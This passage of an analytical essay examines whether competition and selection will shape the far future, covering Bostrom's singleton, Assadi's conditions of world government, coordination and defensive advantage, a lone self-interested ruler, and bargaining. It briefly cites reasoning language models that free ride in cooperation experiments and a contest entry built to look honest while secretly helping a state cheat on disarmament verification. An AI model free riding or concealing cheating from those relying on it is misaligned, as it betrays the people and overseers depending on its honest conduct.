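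These experiments test the dispositions that certain models acquired in training, under a selection rule that the researchers chose. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users switched between models and attitudes for 2,000 generations, but the models never changed and no new strategy could appear. Players were anonymous and could not communicate, build reputations or punish anyone. Developers could not retrain a model that kept ruining the common resource. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risks and of differences between models, and do not claim to predict what real competition would produce.

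More capable models may also behave differently. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, tended to free ride, and another in which language models' contributions to a public good could stay the same even when the good returned nothing. If some of the cooperation in these experiments comes from habit rather than calculation, better reasoning could remove it. Willis and colleagues set their models to low reasoning effort to save money, so their small groups may have been more cooperative than groups of stronger reasoners would be. But better reasoning could also increase cooperation, since an agent that reasons well can see when repeated dealings make cooperation worthwhile.

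## What happens when competition is ended or held in check

The arguments that selection will displace self-interested agents assume that some other type grows faster, wins more wars or attracts more imitators. These arguments no longer hold if somebody can stop that type from spreading. In the earlier growth example, an agent that reinvested everything grew by 3.0% a year, while one that spent a tenth of its income on pleasure grew by 2.7%. A 10% tax on the first agent's income would reduce its growth to 2.7% too. Their shares of wealth would then stay constant indefinitely, even though neither agent's preferences had changed.

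### The case for a singleton

Bostrom proposes holding competition in check if it would otherwise eliminate consciousness or enjoyment. One option is to prevent agents that care only about growth from appearing. He thinks this would require a static society that banned enhancement and experiment, and would come too late anyway because some people already have such preferences. He prefers to tax practices that threaten enjoyable lives and subsidise minds that have such lives.

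One reason Bostrom gives to subsidise people for enjoying themselves is that the long-term survival of happy beings is a public good. A million people may all want such beings to exist in the far future, but each one's contribution makes almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else.

A single country could not keep up this policy for long, because neighbours that cared only about growth would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside rivals, could control evolution.

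According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code that everybody follows and enforces, if the code coordinated their behaviour well enough.

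Egoists might adopt such a code for selfish reasons. Suppose following it lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and followers give each other benefits worth 4 but give outsiders nothing. An egoist then gains by joining if more than a quarter of its partners are followers. Below that share, the code has to spread in some other way.

A singleton also doesn't have to interfere much with its inhabitants' lives. Bostrom says it could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A society of self-interested individuals might therefore last much longer with a singleton than without one, if whoever controls the singleton wants that society to continue.

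### A change that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers the same danger but finds more than one way to avoid it. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have rejected the change, but Stone Age societies had no way to decide together.

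In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that no memoirs survive from people who became farmers against their will. He adds that even if farming was an improvement, nobody chose it for the world. He asks whether people could choose a future beforehand, because the agents that competition produces will probably approve of their own world; a population that had lost all interest in leisure, for example, would not miss it.

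Competition may seem too weak today to have such effects. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules might make them more competitive. He gives two reasons why countries' freedom to keep such policies may be temporary. Income per person can't rise forever if a fixed stock of resources yields only so much wealth, and population growth could then push it back to subsistence. Technology also now changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to it, but selection could catch up if progress stopped.

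Assadi argues that any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence.

### World government

A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants everyone to adopt. States might form one voluntarily, perhaps by giving international bodies the power to enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency can currently withhold help with civilian nuclear power but cannot use force. A new ideology might also unite the world. Assadi notes that someone in the year 600 wondering whether Persia or Byzantium would take over the Middle East would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

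Competition could also end through conquest. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution. If a country that already had 15% pulled ahead in a similar way, it might become strong enough to rule everyone. But several countries could speed up their growth together, and nuclear weapons can protect a country from much richer ones. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence.

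Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, partly because larger political units have emerged over history. Assadi replies that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the future.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that humanity will probably come under one system of governance if it avoids extinction. They mean institutions that settle disputes, help states cooperate and greatly reduce the risk of war, with or without a central world state. They draw on three schools of international relations theory:

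- Realists hold that states seek security above all. Some of them think nuclear weapons make independent states so insecure that they will accept common control. Daniel Deudney favours dividing control over these weapons among several authorities and opposes a single world state.
- Constructivists emphasise ideas such as honour and recognition. Alexander Wendt argues that people will keep struggling until a world state guarantees recognition to everyone, which he guesses will take about 200 years.
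- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war is practically impossible, as it is within the European Union.

Together, these theories support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to. Deudney wants to avoid the world state that Wendt considers the only stable outcome, so at most one of them can be right about where the process ends. The realist John Mearsheimer rejects the conclusion because states won't submit to institutions that serve their rivals and oceans make global conquest too difficult. Jebari and Adler answer that military technology now reaches much further than the British Empire could. This is a good reply to the point about oceans, but they barely examine the dispute about institutions.

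They also cite the growth of trade from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. But countries that trade heavily can still compete to have the fastest-growing economy. A union of states that prevented war but had no power over taxes or copying would leave that competition in place. The paper makes a better case for a long period without great-power war than for an end to selection.

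### Coordination without a world government

Independent parties sometimes control competition by agreement. Assadi gives Elinor Ostrom's example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who had to avoid overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and assigned the spots by lot. Each fisher moved to the next spot every day, so they all got a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the agreement themselves.

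States find this harder, partly because they disagree about their relative strength. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of that, and A has a 60% chance of winning. War is worth 48 to A and 32 to B, so both prefer a 60:40 split. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from war, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Better information would help, but a state that reveals where its missiles are makes them easier to destroy. Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day let a state prove how strong it is without revealing anything else.

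Even with perfect information, the two sides may be unable to trust each other's promises. Suppose they agree on a 60:40 split, but the extra territory raises A's chance of winning a later war to 80%. B could then expect only 16 from war, so A could demand up to 84 of the 100. If B foresees this, it will prefer to fight at once, while it can still expect 32 from war.

One remedy is a deposit that A loses if it makes new demands, as Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed for environmental treaties. In this example the deposit would have to exceed 24, the most that A could gain. The two sides would also need a third party to hold it, one that neither could rob or bribe.

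Rivals could also build a robot together to enforce their treaty. Assadi doubts that they could trust it, and cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software that looked honest but would secretly help a state cheat on nuclear disarmament. The winning program could pass an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. Future minds may be easier to inspect than today's software, but also better at hiding things.

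### A strong advantage for defence

If defence is much easier than attack, people can keep a way of life that would lose in open competition. Assadi's example is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced foragers across the continents but could not reach the most remote islands until ships improved. Until then, the sea protected the islanders without a government or a treaty.

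This is the clearest exception to Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution. Strong coordination is a less clear exception, because Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible singleton. Defence protects only what a group already holds, so self-interested settlers might keep one star system forever while expanders took the rest of the galaxy. Bostrom would still regard that as a disaster because of the lost opportunities, though the settlers might not if they were content with what they had.

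Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that one is inevitable if all three fail. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 70% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50% chance that defence has no strong advantage in that case. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%. To bring this limit below 1%, they would have to consider each condition about 79% likely, given that the earlier ones had failed. The actual probability could be higher, since a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

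### One self-interested ruler

In the extreme case of individual power, a single ruler governs everything for his own benefit. Outside rivals can no longer outcompete him, because nobody can grow without his permission. He also has reasons to look after some public goods. For example, if he owns every fishery, he bears the whole loss from overfishing, so he will prevent it if he is patient and expects to live long enough. His subjects are less secure, since he has no selfish reason to support them once machines can do their work.

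How long he keeps control depends on the risk of losing it and on how that risk changes over time. If it is 0.1% every year, he has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. The table compares this with other possibilities that start from the same 0.1%:

| Yearly chance of losing control | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% |
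| Falls slowly, to a half by year 1,000 and a tenth by year 9,000 | 50% | 9% |
| Halves every century | 87% | 87% |
| Doubles every 1,000 years | 24% | Practically 0% |

In the second row, the ruler still loses control eventually, because the remaining risks keep adding up. In the third row, the risks shrink so fast that he has about an 87% chance of never losing control. Bostrom hopes for this kind of decline when he suggests that a singleton should demand stricter checks on the loyalty of new colonists as technology improves, but a tyrant could use the same method.

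Subordinates are the most obvious danger to a ruler. Suppose ten officials can overthrow the ruler if they all keep the plot secret. Each plotter gains 20 if the plot succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, while an informer receives 5. An official does better to inform unless there is at least an 87.5% chance that the other nine will stay silent. If each of them is 98% reliable, that chance is about 83% and the plot fails. If each is 99% reliable, it is about 91% and the plot can go ahead. Mind-reading technology would help the ruler find traitors, but it would also help traitors find one another, so he would want sole access to it.

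The ruler could replace his officials with machines. Assadi thinks that advanced AI systems might preserve their goals indefinitely, since they need not age and someone could restore an earlier version if their goals drifted. The ruler would then depend completely on having given them the right goals.

Succession is a danger to any ruler who can die, because his heir gains power sooner if he dies early. Assadi notes that a cure for ageing might allow leaders to stay in power indefinitely. A ruler who is an emulation could also protect himself from accidents by keeping backup copies in different places. But if someone started a backup while he was still running, he would face a rival with the same memories, ambitions and claim to the throne.

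Even a secure ruler may not remain self-interested for 10,000 years. He might get bored with his pleasures or come to care about his subjects. The safety pacts that Bostrom proposes could keep his values stable, but they would give other agents the power to alter his mind, and a ruler who feared his subordinates could hardly allow that.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought doubts that a global dictator, given good enough conditions, would probably discover what makes the future valuable and then pursue it, though some readers of the paper's drafts thought so. Even with superintelligent advisers and no factual mistakes, people who start from different values may reach different conclusions, and some may have no interest in acting on what they find.

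### Hanson's reasons for keeping competition

Robin Hanson, whose work Assadi draws on, worries much more about ending competition. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he observes that many people now see competition between governments as nearly obsolete and expect good people to design society together. His own forecasts have relied mostly on competition and selection.

One of Hanson's objections is what he calls "rot". As Assadi summarises it, organisms age, and firms, legal systems and software also seem to get worse over time, so a world government might decay if nothing competed with it. Competition may not stop a particular firm from decaying, but it lets a better one replace it, whereas a world government would have no replacement ready. Hanson also fears that a single global system might destroy itself or forbid expansion into space. He might accept such risks if all the alternatives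 led to a future worth almost nothing, but he doesn't think they do.

*Dangers of Competent Governance* proposes judging governance by preference, effectiveness and adaptiveness. A world government that efficiently did what its citizens wanted could still fail to be adaptive. Bostrom acknowledges a similar danger, that the subjects of a bad singleton would have no better-run neighbour to copy, flee to or ask for help. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within its borders. But a ruler who feared challengers would have a reason not to, because a flourishing region could become a rival.

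However, decay might not bring down a bad government. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable. Its leaders would find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes threatened them. If Caplan is right, decay could make life under a world government worse for a very long time before the government fell.

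Hanson's objections are strong reasons not to create a world government hastily, but continued competition would not protect today's kinds of people either, because self-interested agents would have to compete with superorganisms and single-minded expanders.

### Bargains between agents with different aims

Agents that want different things may not need a common ruler if they can divide resources in a way that suits them all. Forethought considers this the most likely route, under the right conditions, to a future that achieves most of its potential value. It expects some people to agree about what is good and the rest to trade or compromise with them.

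Forethought doesn't expect everyone to agree, even though most people today value health, wealth and freedom. These are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may disappear once people have plenty of them and must decide how to use them. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible might create minds in constant bliss, which could look worthless to someone who wants people to fulfil their ambitions. The philosopher William MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%, partly because of these arguments about convergence and compromise.

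Differences in aims can make a bargain easier. Suppose an egoist cares only about the nearest 10% of a galaxy's stars, while another agent wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind where they are. If they divide every region equally, each gets half of what it could have had alone. If the egoist takes the near stars and the other agent takes the rest, the egoist gets everything it wants and the other gets 90% of the stars.

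That deal leaves the egoist next to a neighbour with nine times as many stars, so he needs assurance that the neighbour won't take his as well. A strong defence or a permanent commitment he could verify would provide it. Without either, he might do better to insist on an equal split, although both would get less of what they want.

How quickly the parties become satisfied also matters. Suppose a war would double the winner's wealth and leave the loser with a tenth of what it had. An agent whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth would fight only if its chance of winning were above 77%, while one whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its wealth would fight at anything above 47%. Assadi reports an argument by Ben Garfinkel that prosperity makes conflict less attractive because people become satiated quickly. That is encouraging for bargains between egoists who want comfortable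 lives, but Assadi warns that future minds may not share this feature of human psychology.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people should manage the far future by adapting existing liberal institutions instead of inventing radical new ones. Property rights and courts already allow people with conflicting aims to live together, and a society of self-interested agents could use them too. But courts work because the state is stronger than the people who appear before them. Agents as powerful as states would need some other way to enforce their bargains. Lukas Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that this problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.
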